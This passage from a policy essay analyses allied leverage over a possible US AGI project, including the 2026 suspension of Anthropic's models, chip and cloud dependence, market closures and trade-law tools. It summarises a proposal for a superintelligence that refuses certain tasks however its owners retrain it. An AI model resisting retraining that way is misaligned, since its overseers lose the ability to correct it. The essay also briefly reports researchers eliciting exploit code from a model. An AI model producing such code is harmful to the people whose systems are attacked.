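| AI chips | Months | Very low while chips are scarce | Planned quotas for some NATO members, 2025 |
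| Chip design software | Days to months | High for TSMC, low for most others | None |
| Dollar payments | Hours to days | High for a large ally | Turkey, 2018 |
| Weapons, parts and intelligence | Days for intelligence, months for parts | Low to moderate | Turkey, 2019; Ukraine, 2025 |
| Military protection | Depends on the ally's enemies | Very high | South Korea, 1970s; Taiwan, 1988 |

### The directive of June 2026

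On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find and fix software flaws. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

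Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he cited concerns such services in a short list of countries. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm, Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using it against every foreign person in the world.

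Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Those who lost access included foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access to Mythos when the order came. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

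The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

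The ban ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The models had been offline for 18 days. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

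No allied government is known to have retaliated or threatened to. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. President Macron sought a way to supply the models through "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in Evian, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that French civil servants would get a tool built on models from the French company Mistral, according to Bergen and Nussbaum (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on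 notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments even joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, while the ban was still in force.

This restraint is limited evidence about the allies' resolve, because the order was probably not aimed at them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government was trying to deal with a safety problem and that export control, which works by nationality, was the only legal tool immediately available. That reading fits the fact that Americans lost access too, and US officials' hints that they would lift the ban for everyone instead of exempting Britain. The allies also had little to gain by punishing, so B in the credibility test was close to zero. They could expect the models to return, and in the meantime they could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s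 Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) rates as comparable to Fable.

### What losing the models would cost

The same article expects losing Fable to do Europe only modest harm in the short run, because few European public services or critical systems yet depend on leading American models. The harm would grow as more of them did. For example, if losing all American frontier models cut Dutch output by half a percent, the Netherlands would lose about €6 billion a year. That is slightly more than ASML earned from the United States in 2025, so losing the models would more than double the cost to the Dutch of an embargo limited to American customers.

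The June ban hurt the United States too. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that it put American AI leadership at risk, according to DW. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argued that the ban undercut the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. AI Frontiers compared keeping the ban to telling Anthropic to stop developing models, because foreign staff are essential to the American laboratories. But a ban on one country would avoid most of this harm. AI companies already refuse service to some countries, and the government could exempt employees. A ban imposed in a dispute with the Netherlands would therefore hurt the United States less than the June ban did.

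The legal basis for cutting off foreign users may be weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. American rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, which usually means handing over something like source code. Someone who sends a prompt sees the model's answer but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a method called distillation. A customer sued on 23 June, but the models had already been off for 11 days. In a crisis over AGI, a court ruling might come too late to help the partners.

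### Cloud services, chips and design software

Most countries depend almost entirely on American companies for cloud computing, according to Chatham House. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70% of the European market. They could suspend a customer's account within minutes, and a hospital or ministry that kept its records with them might need months to move. But widespread suspensions would put at risk the roughly €40 billion a year that European customers pay these three companies, and customers elsewhere would wonder whether they were next. Washington would probably prefer to target particular people or agencies. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who then lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software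 with a German product.

Withholding AI chips would work more slowly, because the partners' installed chips would keep running. But it would cost the United States almost nothing during a shortage, because American cloud companies would buy the chips instead. The Biden administration came close to rationing chips to allies in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put western Europe in a favoured tier and much of eastern Europe in a lower tier with limits on chip imports. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before the limits took effect.

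Nearly every chip designer in the partner countries uses software from Synopsys, Cadence or the American arm of Siemens. Washington stopped sales of this software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again in July. An ally cut off in the same way could finish some designs with the copies it had, but it would lose updates immediately and the programs themselves as its licences expired. A German maker of car chips would be a safer target for Washington than TSMC, which needs the same software to prepare Nvidia's designs for production.

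Washington has leverage over South Korea's memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, because both run large factories in China full of American equipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end their standing permission to bring in more. Shortly before the permission lapsed, it granted them annual licences for 2026. The change was meant to control China's chip industry, and Seoul had done nothing to provoke it. But Washington can now easily threaten not to renew the licences, which would damage both companies and do little harm to the United States.

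### Dollars

The dollar is on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades, so a large bank that can't make dollar payments can hardly operate internationally. Other banks avoid anyone under American sanctions, for fear of losing their own access. In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, it threatened foreign companies that continued to trade there. The EU forbade European companies to comply, and Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel called INSTEX. Most large European companies left Iran anyway. INSTEX completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

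The United States targeted Turkey, a NATO member, more directly. In August 2018 it imposed sanctions on two Turkish ministers over the detention of an American pastor and raised tariffs on Turkish metals. The lira lost about a quarter of its value that month, and a Turkish court released the pastor in October. Turkey already had high inflation and large foreign debts, so the same measures would do less harm to the Netherlands or Japan.

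Cutting off the whole banking system of a rich ally would also do great damage in New York. Japanese investors alone hold more than $1 trillion of US government debt, and a panic among them would raise American borrowing costs. Sanctions on individual ministers or officials are much more believable. Sanctioning ASML would be a less credible threat, because the company could then no longer service the machines in Intel's factories.

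### Weapons and military protection

European members of NATO bought about 64% of their imported weapons from the United States between 2020 and 2024. Many of them, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia, fly the F-35 fighter, which needs American spare parts, software and regularly updated data on enemy radars. If the United States cut off this support, the aircraft would still fly at first, but fewer would be ready each month.

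The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 because it had bought Russian air defence missiles. Turkey had ordered about 100 aircraft and received none for its own use. But Turkish companies made some 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon kept buying them for about three more years because it needed time to find other suppliers. The expulsion also failed to make Turkey give up the missiles, which it kept for years afterwards.

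The United States can stop sharing intelligence much sooner. In early March 2025 it suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence with it. Within about a week, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, however, and a country at peace could hold out longer than one in the middle of a war.

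Withdrawing protection altogether is the largest threat, and its effect is the hardest to estimate. It hurts an ally only if someone then attacks or intimidates that ally, and it hurts less if the ally had already stopped relying on American protection. Bergen and Nussbaum described US allies in June 2026 as already shaken by the Iran war and by Trump's wavering commitment to NATO. European countries that have rearmed because of such doubts have less to lose from an American withdrawal than they did ten years ago. The United States would also lose bases that it uses for its own operations in the Middle East and Asia.

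### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea could do more than any other partners to stop the supply of finished AI chips, and they need American protection the most. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, which borders a nuclear-armed enemy. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States. American law commits Washington to sell it weapons but leaves open whether American forces would defend it.

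South Korea spent about $43 billion on defence in 2025. If it had to spend twice as much without the United States, the extra $43 billion a year would be about as large as SK Hynix's sales to American customers, which were around $45 billion. Punishing the United States would then cost South Korea some $88 billion a year in lost sales and extra defence spending, or about 5% of its GDP, before any other American response. A government that expected permanent subordination to a foreign AGI might accept that cost, but one quarrelling over a delayed inspection clearly would not.

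Taiwan could not replace American help with any amount of spending. Losing all of TSMC's North American sales would cost Taiwan about a tenth of its GDP each year. If the Taiwanese valued their independence at only ten times annual GDP, a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of losing it would be an equally large expected loss. Many would put both the value of independence and the rise in risk far higher. An embargo on the United States would therefore be reasonable for Taiwan only if it thought American protection was already worthless or a runaway AGI project was more dangerous than China.

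Washington has used this dependence before. In the mid-1970s, South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship, and Seoul cancelled it. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of a secret weapons programme, the United States made Taiwan close its research reactor. Neither country then had a chokepoint to threaten in return.

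If Taiwan embargoed chips, the United States could threaten to stop defending it, but that threat is hard to believe while Taiwan's factories make nearly all American AI processors. A Chinese attack would probably stop those factories, so abandoning Taiwan would have the same effect as the embargo Washington wanted to end. The threat becomes easier to believe as TSMC's production in Arizona grows, and a government that already had AGI and enough chips might not care about the factories in Taiwan. Washington can credibly threaten smaller steps today, such as delaying arms deliveries or canceling training, and Taipei would have to guess how Beijing would interpret them.

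South Korea has a different kind of protection against abandonment, because it could build nuclear weapons. President Nixon's withdrawal of some 20,000 troops in 1971 helped to start a South Korean nuclear weapons programme, which his successors then had to stop. If the United States abandoned South Korea now, it would have to expect another such programme, in a country that is much richer than it was then and has a large nuclear industry.

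### Turning to China

Partners can lower R, and so make their threats more credible, if they have an outside option (something to fall back on without American help).

Another Forethought essay considers how "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could avoid being left behind by an American superintelligence. It concludes that their only alternative to dependence on the United States is China. The author argues that Washington needs their help to stay ahead of Beijing, and that they should provide it but insist on frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused and China offered access, the author thinks they should be ready to sell China their chips and chipmaking equipment instead. The author admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

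This threat is attractive because it affects three quantities at once. Chinese models would replace some of what the partners lost, which lowers R. Chinese buyers would replace some of the lost customers, which lowers C. A stronger China would also make an American lead less secure, which lowers G, the gain from defecting. Ordinary embargoes lower only G, by slowing the United States down.

However, China could not replace the largest items in the table. It has too few AI chips for its own companies, its currency is no substitute for the dollar, and Taiwan and Japan want protection from it. It has also punished trading partners. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed dozens of Chinese shops belonging to Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land. The Dutch have less to fear from Beijing and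 could turn to it more easily, but Washington could block most of ASML's sales to China, which would leave them with little to offer.

Preparing to turn to China might also provoke the United States into withholding its best models, which is what the preparation was meant to deter. The essay recommends that partners build a relationship with China early, because the threat gives them no leverage unless it is credible. But a US government that saw them doing so would have a good reason to keep its best models from them. Using Chinese models for office work while keeping chipmaking equipment out of China would be less provocative, but it would also be a weaker threat.

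The essay also proposes that, in case they lose their economic weight, the partners demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help conquer or coerce other countries, however its owners retrain it. The author thinks the United States might agree, because it could still become as rich as it liked. But the author acknowledges that the promise would bind only if Americans could never again overrule the system, even by changing the law or building another one, and that foreign inspectors could hardly verify this. The partners would have to ask before the United States pulled too far ahead. The essay also suggests that they obtain the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Destroying the data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power and would risk war.

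### An allied frontier model

The partners could also build their own leading model. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded a week after the June directive, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion works out to $125 billion a year, roughly 0.4% of the combined GDP of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Five American technology companies planned to invest more than $500 billion in 2026.

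Leicht thinks this is the only strategy that would guarantee the partners frontier AI, because every other plan depends on American models staying on sale or cheaper ones being good enough. He still thinks the project probably won't happen. It has no obvious customers, so finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture. He also complains in *The Moonshot* that nobody who talks of reaching the frontier has worked out how to protect the project from American coercion and from voters at home at the same time.

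American coercion could start on the first day, because the project would have to buy its chips from American companies and Washington could refuse the licences. Leicht guesses that it would need 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 7 million H100s at 2.3 each. That is four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and about a fifth of estimated world sales in 2026. He asks why a government that had just called Fable too dangerous for foreigners would help Europeans build their own. Researchers would also need American coding agents, the AI systems that now write much of the software at leading laboratories, until they had trained a replacement. Beyond chips and software, Leicht expects Washington to retaliate through tariffs or by withholding intelligence or support for Ukraine.

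The partners could bargain for the chips, since Nvidia cannot make them without Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, but that would use up their leverage just to get the project started. They also start far behind. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) counted about 14 times as much AI compute in the United States as in the other six G7 countries together. Its totals are far below Epoch AI's, so it must have missed most of the world's chips, but the gap is too wide for the missing chips to change the conclusion that the partners are behind.

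Time is the most serious problem for partners who want to deter a breach. If the United States had a 25% chance each year of becoming immune to punishment, it would have only a 32% chance of still being vulnerable when a four-year project finished. A treaty like Forethought's also forbids members to train large models on their own, so partners who trained one before the United States broke the agreement would be breaking it themselves. They could legally prepare data centres, power and staff, which might cut the delay by a year or two.

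guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that it will serve as an argument for doing nothing. Governments that cannot find $500 billion may conclude that smaller sums are useless. Leicht himself prefers that partners first make themselves hard to replace in the American supply chain. In Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, the aim is a deliberate policy for importing AI, somewhere between trusting that the market will always provide it and insisting on building everything at home.

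### Open-weight models

The cheapest fallback for a partner cut off from American models is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy, which Washington cannot recall. AI Frontiers puts these models only months behind the best American ones and thinks they would be good enough for most work in the European economy. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's own tests also suggest this, since Kimi K2.7 reproduced the findings that had alarmed the US government.

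This makes a ban on today's models a fairly weak response to an embargo. If open models did 80% of the work, the Dutch loss in the earlier example would drop from €6 billion a year to about €1.2 billion. The partners would still need chips to run the open models, and some of the computers on their territory belong to American cloud companies. Banks and ministries might also hesitate to trust Chinese software with their data. They could use European models such as Mistral's for sensitive work, though these are weaker.

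A gap of a few months matters most in cybersecurity, where an attacker with the better model can find flaws before the defender does. Leicht thinks it could eventually matter almost everywhere. If a company with better AI always reached the next product a few months earlier, it could patent the results and use what it learned to move even faster. He adds that this depends on how fast the rest of the economy moves. A new material gives little advantage if both sides then need two years to build a factory to make it.

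Open models would help the partners least after a successful defection. A government that had seized AGI would not publish the weights, and would probably stop selling access to anything close to it. Other developers would then find it harder to distill American models, and open models could go from months behind to years behind. Chinese developers might also stop publishing once their models became valuable enough to keep secret. The partners could keep using the copies they had, which would protect their offices and factories from disruption but would not match the system they had lost.

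## Closing markets to American AI companies

Canada, Australia and New Zealand control no chokepoint in chipmaking, but their companies and ministries, like those of Europe, Japan and South Korea, buy American software, cloud services and AI. Closing these markets is therefore the only economic punishment that every weaker member could join. It would cost American companies money but would not directly stop any of their chips.

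| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Tax American goods at the border | AI models and cloud services do not pass through customs |
| Digital services tax | Tax the revenue that large companies earn from local users | Companies pass much of it on to customers |
| Procurement ban | Ministries, hospitals and schools stop buying American services | Existing contracts may run for years |
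| Service restrictions | Forbid some or all sales of cloud computing and AI | Local users lose services they rely on |
| Suspended intellectual property rights | Let local firms copy American software and use American patents without paying | The weights of the best models are secret, so there is nothing to copy |
| Fines | Penalise breaches of competition, privacy or AI law | The company must actually have broken the law |

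Tariffs would mostly hurt American exporters outside the AI industry, such as farmers and carmakers. A digital services tax would fall more directly on AI companies, but advertisers and other customers would pay part of it. When Canada introduced such a tax, for example, Google added a surcharge to advertisements shown there. Customers would keep the service, so a tax would harm the punishing country far less than a ban.

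A complete ban on American AI would hurt local users about as much as an American decision to cut them off. In the credibility test, the ban would raise C, the partner's own cost of punishing, but lower R, the harm from American retaliation, because withholding American models would do no further harm to a partner that had already banned them. Washington could still threaten other measures, such as tariffs or the withdrawal of military support.

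EU law allows large fines. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU can fine a dominant online platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be about $35 billion. The limit for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act is normally 3%. But companies can appeal, and a court would probably annul a fine that the Commission imposed to punish the US government. Even ordinary enforcement already provokes the US government. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, after an investigation of more than four years, President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

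### What the companies would lose

The large cloud companies report how much of their revenue comes from abroad. The figures in the table are from their annual reports, except Anthropic's foreign share, which Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) took from a draft of the company's prospectus.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Share from outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
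| Alphabet | 2024 | $350 billion | 51% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $282 billion | 49% |
| Amazon | 2024 | $638 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | About 33% |

These totals include much besides AI. Most of Amazon's foreign revenue comes from retail, and most of Alphabet's comes from advertising. OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown, but Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least two-thirds of those users live abroad, though many of them pay nothing.

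Anthropic has grown so quickly that its 2025 figures are a poor guide to what it could lose now. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It took in another $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, if a third still came from abroad, foreign customers were paying about $23 billion a year. The partners might account for two-thirds of that, or $15 billion.

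A ban would also have to cover resellers, because about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. A European government that blocked Anthropic's own website but still allowed sales through Amazon's cloud would miss much of the business.

Lost sales would hurt more because Anthropic cannot easily cut its costs. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing at $895 billion, with $70 billion due in the year from October 2026. Not all of this is fixed, but *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for even if it did not use the capacity.

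At present, however, Anthropic has too little computing power. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity, the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. Losing all its foreign customers would have cost it a third of that quarter's revenue, or $5.7 billion, but it could have used the freed capacity to serve American customers and rented much less at short notice. The saving might have offset most of the lost revenue. The ban would hurt more in a few years, if the capacity that Anthropic has already ordered arrived and there were too few customers to pay for it.

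If the partners close their markets during a shortage of computing power, they free up capacity in the United States. A US government running a secret AGI project could then rent the capacity that had served customers in Paris and Tokyo. The punishment would speed up the breach, and the companies would have a new customer to replace the ones they had lost.

### Whether lost revenue would deter Washington

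Alphabet and Microsoft together took in about $317 billion in revenue outside the United States in the periods above. If 60% of this came from the weaker members and they stopped all of it, including search advertising and office software, the companies would lose $190 billion in revenue a year. If their costs fell in proportion and their profit margin were 40%, they would lose about $75 billion in profit. The true loss would be between the two figures, or 0.25% to 0.6% of American GDP.

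This loss might be small compared with the gains from AGI. If the defector has a 25% chance each year of becoming immune to punishment, a lasting loss is worth only 2.1 times its yearly amount. The closure would therefore deter only a defection worth less than about $160 billion to $400 billion. A government that expected AGI to raise national income by 2% for just one year would expect to gain $600 billion. Adding Amazon, Meta and Apple could double the loss, but that would matter little to a government that expected lasting supremacy.

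Financial markets could make the punishment faster. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so they would fall on the day the partners announced the closure. At 25 times earnings, a lasting loss of $75 billion a year in profit would cut the companies' market value by nearly $2 trillion. American voters would feel that loss through their pensions well before the companies reported a bad quarter. But investors would also react to the defection itself, and the same shares could rise if investors expected the companies to profit as contractors on a national AGI project.

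The companies would certainly lobby Washington, though not necessarily to comply with the agreement. American technology companies have generally responded to foreign digital taxes by asking Washington to get them withdrawn, and Washington has threatened tariffs in response. In an AGI dispute, the companies' interests would also differ from one another. A company with half its revenue abroad and no part in the national project would want the breach repaired, while the company Washington had chosen to run the project would want to continue it.

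Anthropic, for example, might have mixed motives and limited influence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect most of the board, and the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so ordinary investors who were losing money could not force the company to lobby. Its leaders might oppose a reckless national project for safety reasons, but according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), the company warns investors that its safety views could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". The government would probably be more receptive to Alphabet and Microsoft.

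### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has a law for retaliating against economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, partly because of American pressure during Trump's first term, according to BIA's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*. It took effect two years later as *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023). It applies when a foreign country tries to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a policy by using or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment.

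Breaking an AGI agreement would not normally fit this definition. If the United States seized the joint system because it wanted the system, it would not be pressing Europe to change any policy. The June 2026 order that switched off Anthropic's models for foreigners would not have fitted either, since it demanded nothing of European governments. The instrument would become available if the Europeans punished the breach in some other way and Washington threatened tariffs to make them stop, and it could then help them withstand that counter-punishment. The MATCH Act comes closer to the definition, because it would impose American controls on allies that refused to adopt their own. Hlaváček (2026), in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire*, expects a similar conflict between the instrument and new American sanctions legislation.

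The procedure has five steps.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Decide whether it is coercion | Council of national ministers, by qualified majority | Normally 8 to 10 weeks |
| Hold talks and assess whether to respond | Commission | Up to 6 months, or longer if justified |
| Approve countermeasures | Committee of member states, by qualified majority | No fixed limit |
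| Put them into effect | Commission sets the date | Normally up to 3 months later |

If every step took the maximum time allowed, the first countermeasure would take effect after about 15 months. At a 25% yearly chance of immunity, there would be a 30% chance that the defector was already immune by then. The Commission could move much faster, because it doesn't have to use all the time allowed and, in justified cases, can skip the formal warning before measures apply. It would still need to win two qualified-majority votes, each requiring at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, Italy, Greece and Hungary together could block either vote.

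Once those votes are won, the EU can take almost any measure in the first table except fines. It can raise tariffs, exclude American suppliers from public contracts, restrict services, investment and banking, and suspend intellectual property rights. It can also restrict exports, including goods already subject to export control. This appears to let a majority of member states withhold ASML's lithography machines, a decision that otherwise belongs to the Dutch government. The EU can target a single company only if it has close links to the foreign government, for example by acting under its direction. A laboratory running a secret national project might well meet that condition.

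Countermeasures must also be proportionate and must not exceed the injury to the EU, which seriously weakens deterrence. Suppose a breach would gain the United States 100 and injure the EU by 60. Even if the United States were certain to be punished, it would lose at most 60, so it would go ahead. The limit doesn't weaken deterrence when the victim loses more than the offender gains, as is common with tariffs, but AGI might be worth far more to the United States than the EU could prove it had lost. The Commission must also consult European businesses before it acts and try to limit the harm to them.

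The EU is not known to have used the instrument against anyone. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, blames the Council's first vote, because ministers who fear a confrontation can refuse to call something coercion before anyone has proposed a response. The paper proposes letting the Commission make that finding while member states keep control of the response. This would save up to ten weeks but would probably not produce many more countermeasures, since ministers who fear retaliation could still vote against the response, when the costs are clearer.

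Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) agree in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already has the tool it needs to respond to coercion and that the obstacle is political. France and Germany nevertheless want a new rapid-response measure, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade* (2026). Germany's support matters more than the proposal's details, because the German government has usually been among the more cautious in trade disputes with the United States.

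### Tariffs as a membership fee

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where each country would like the others to cut emissions while it avoids the expense. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would price carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product because it would be simpler and would hurt non-members more.

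Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the tariffs it would face outside the club, which is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Without tariffs, the club collapses and regions cut emissions little more than they would alone. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% brings in nearly every region. At $50, it takes a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, is too low to sustain a large club.

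The result is encouraging for agreements that ask little of their members. But the required tariff rises with the cost of staying in, and giving up a national AGI project might cost the United States much more than any of these carbon prices. The model also leaves out retaliation, which is the partners' main worry. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. Importers in the model also gain from a modest tariff, as they do in Maggi's. In the notation of the credibility test, C is therefore negative and R is zero, so the threat is bound to be credible.

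After Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, two studies used general equilibrium models to examine whether tariffs could bring it back. These models calculate how prices, production and trade adjust across the world economy. *Can tariffs be used to enforce Paris climate commitments?* (Niven Winchester, 2018) first considered charges on the carbon emitted in making American exports. These would have cost the United States less than keeping its climate pledge, so they would not have changed its decision. Tariffs set at the level that most benefited the importing countries gave it a much stronger incentive to comply.

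*Paris after Trump* (2017), by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, models carbon tariffs against a United States that can retaliate with tariffs on everything it imports. Because of that retaliation, carbon tariffs in the model are not a credible threat and would not deter the United States from leaving the Paris Agreement. The threat of a full tariff war with Europe and China might deter it, because the war could leave the United States worse off than complying. But China would lose so much in that war that it should prefer to let the United States leave, so its threat to fight one is not credible. Members of an AGI coalition would have stronger reasons to punish the United States than China had in 2017, but they also depend on American protection, which the model does not include.

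### Small and large countries at the World Trade Organization

A small country can win a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against the United States and still not get it to comply. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American restrictions on online gambling broke a commitment to open the market. It won, and the WTO's appeal judges largely upheld the ruling in 2005. When the United States did not comply, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but in 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year.

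Antigua could hardly use even that, because it imported too little from the United States for tariffs to matter, and blocking American services would mostly have hurt its own people. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights, and the WTO gave final permission in January 2013. Antigua considered selling American films, music and software on a website without paying their owners. The US government called this piracy and warned that it would endanger a settlement. Antigua never opened the site and has collected nothing by retaliating. By the end of 2026 the unused award had grown to about $400 million.

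Brazil did better with the same tactic. It won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate, partly by suspending intellectual property rights. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs within a month and began consulting on which patents and copyrights to suspend. In April the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, but it kept most of the subsidies for several more years.

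The EU got full compliance in 2003, when it was about to impose tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods in a dispute over steel. It had chosen products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election, such as Florida oranges. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs that December. American companies that used steel also wanted them removed, and Bush could say that the tariffs had already achieved their purpose.

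The EU and Brazil had large markets and a date on which punishment would start, while Antigua had neither. But all three disputes were about modest sums, and the United States could give way without losing anything it considered vital. An AGI coalition that set a date would still have to ask the United States for much more.

### Europe and Canada in 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced a 20% tariff on most goods from the EU, then paused it for negotiations. In July he threatened 30%. The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but did not impose them or use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. On 27 July it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

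The EU's bargaining position depended on what it threatened. In 2024 it sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States and bought only about €335 billion, so Washington had more imports to tax. In services, the EU bought about €480 billion and sold about €335 billion. Some of those purchases are payments between branches of the same American company, but services were still probably Europe's best target, and the Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been most useful there. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said the talks were also about security and Ukraine, which is good evidence that military dependence made Europe less willing to retaliate even in a dispute about tariffs.

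Canada gave way sooner. Its digital services tax took 3% of the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, backdated to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025, and American companies expected to owe about $2 billion. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada sent about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it stood to lose far more than the tax was worth. It gained very little by conceding. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%.

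The United States has since made larger threats over the same issue. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from any EU country that introduced a new digital services tax. Partners that tax American AI companies to punish the United States should expect at least as strong a reaction, because the EU countries were only trying to raise revenue.

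### The Greenland tariffs

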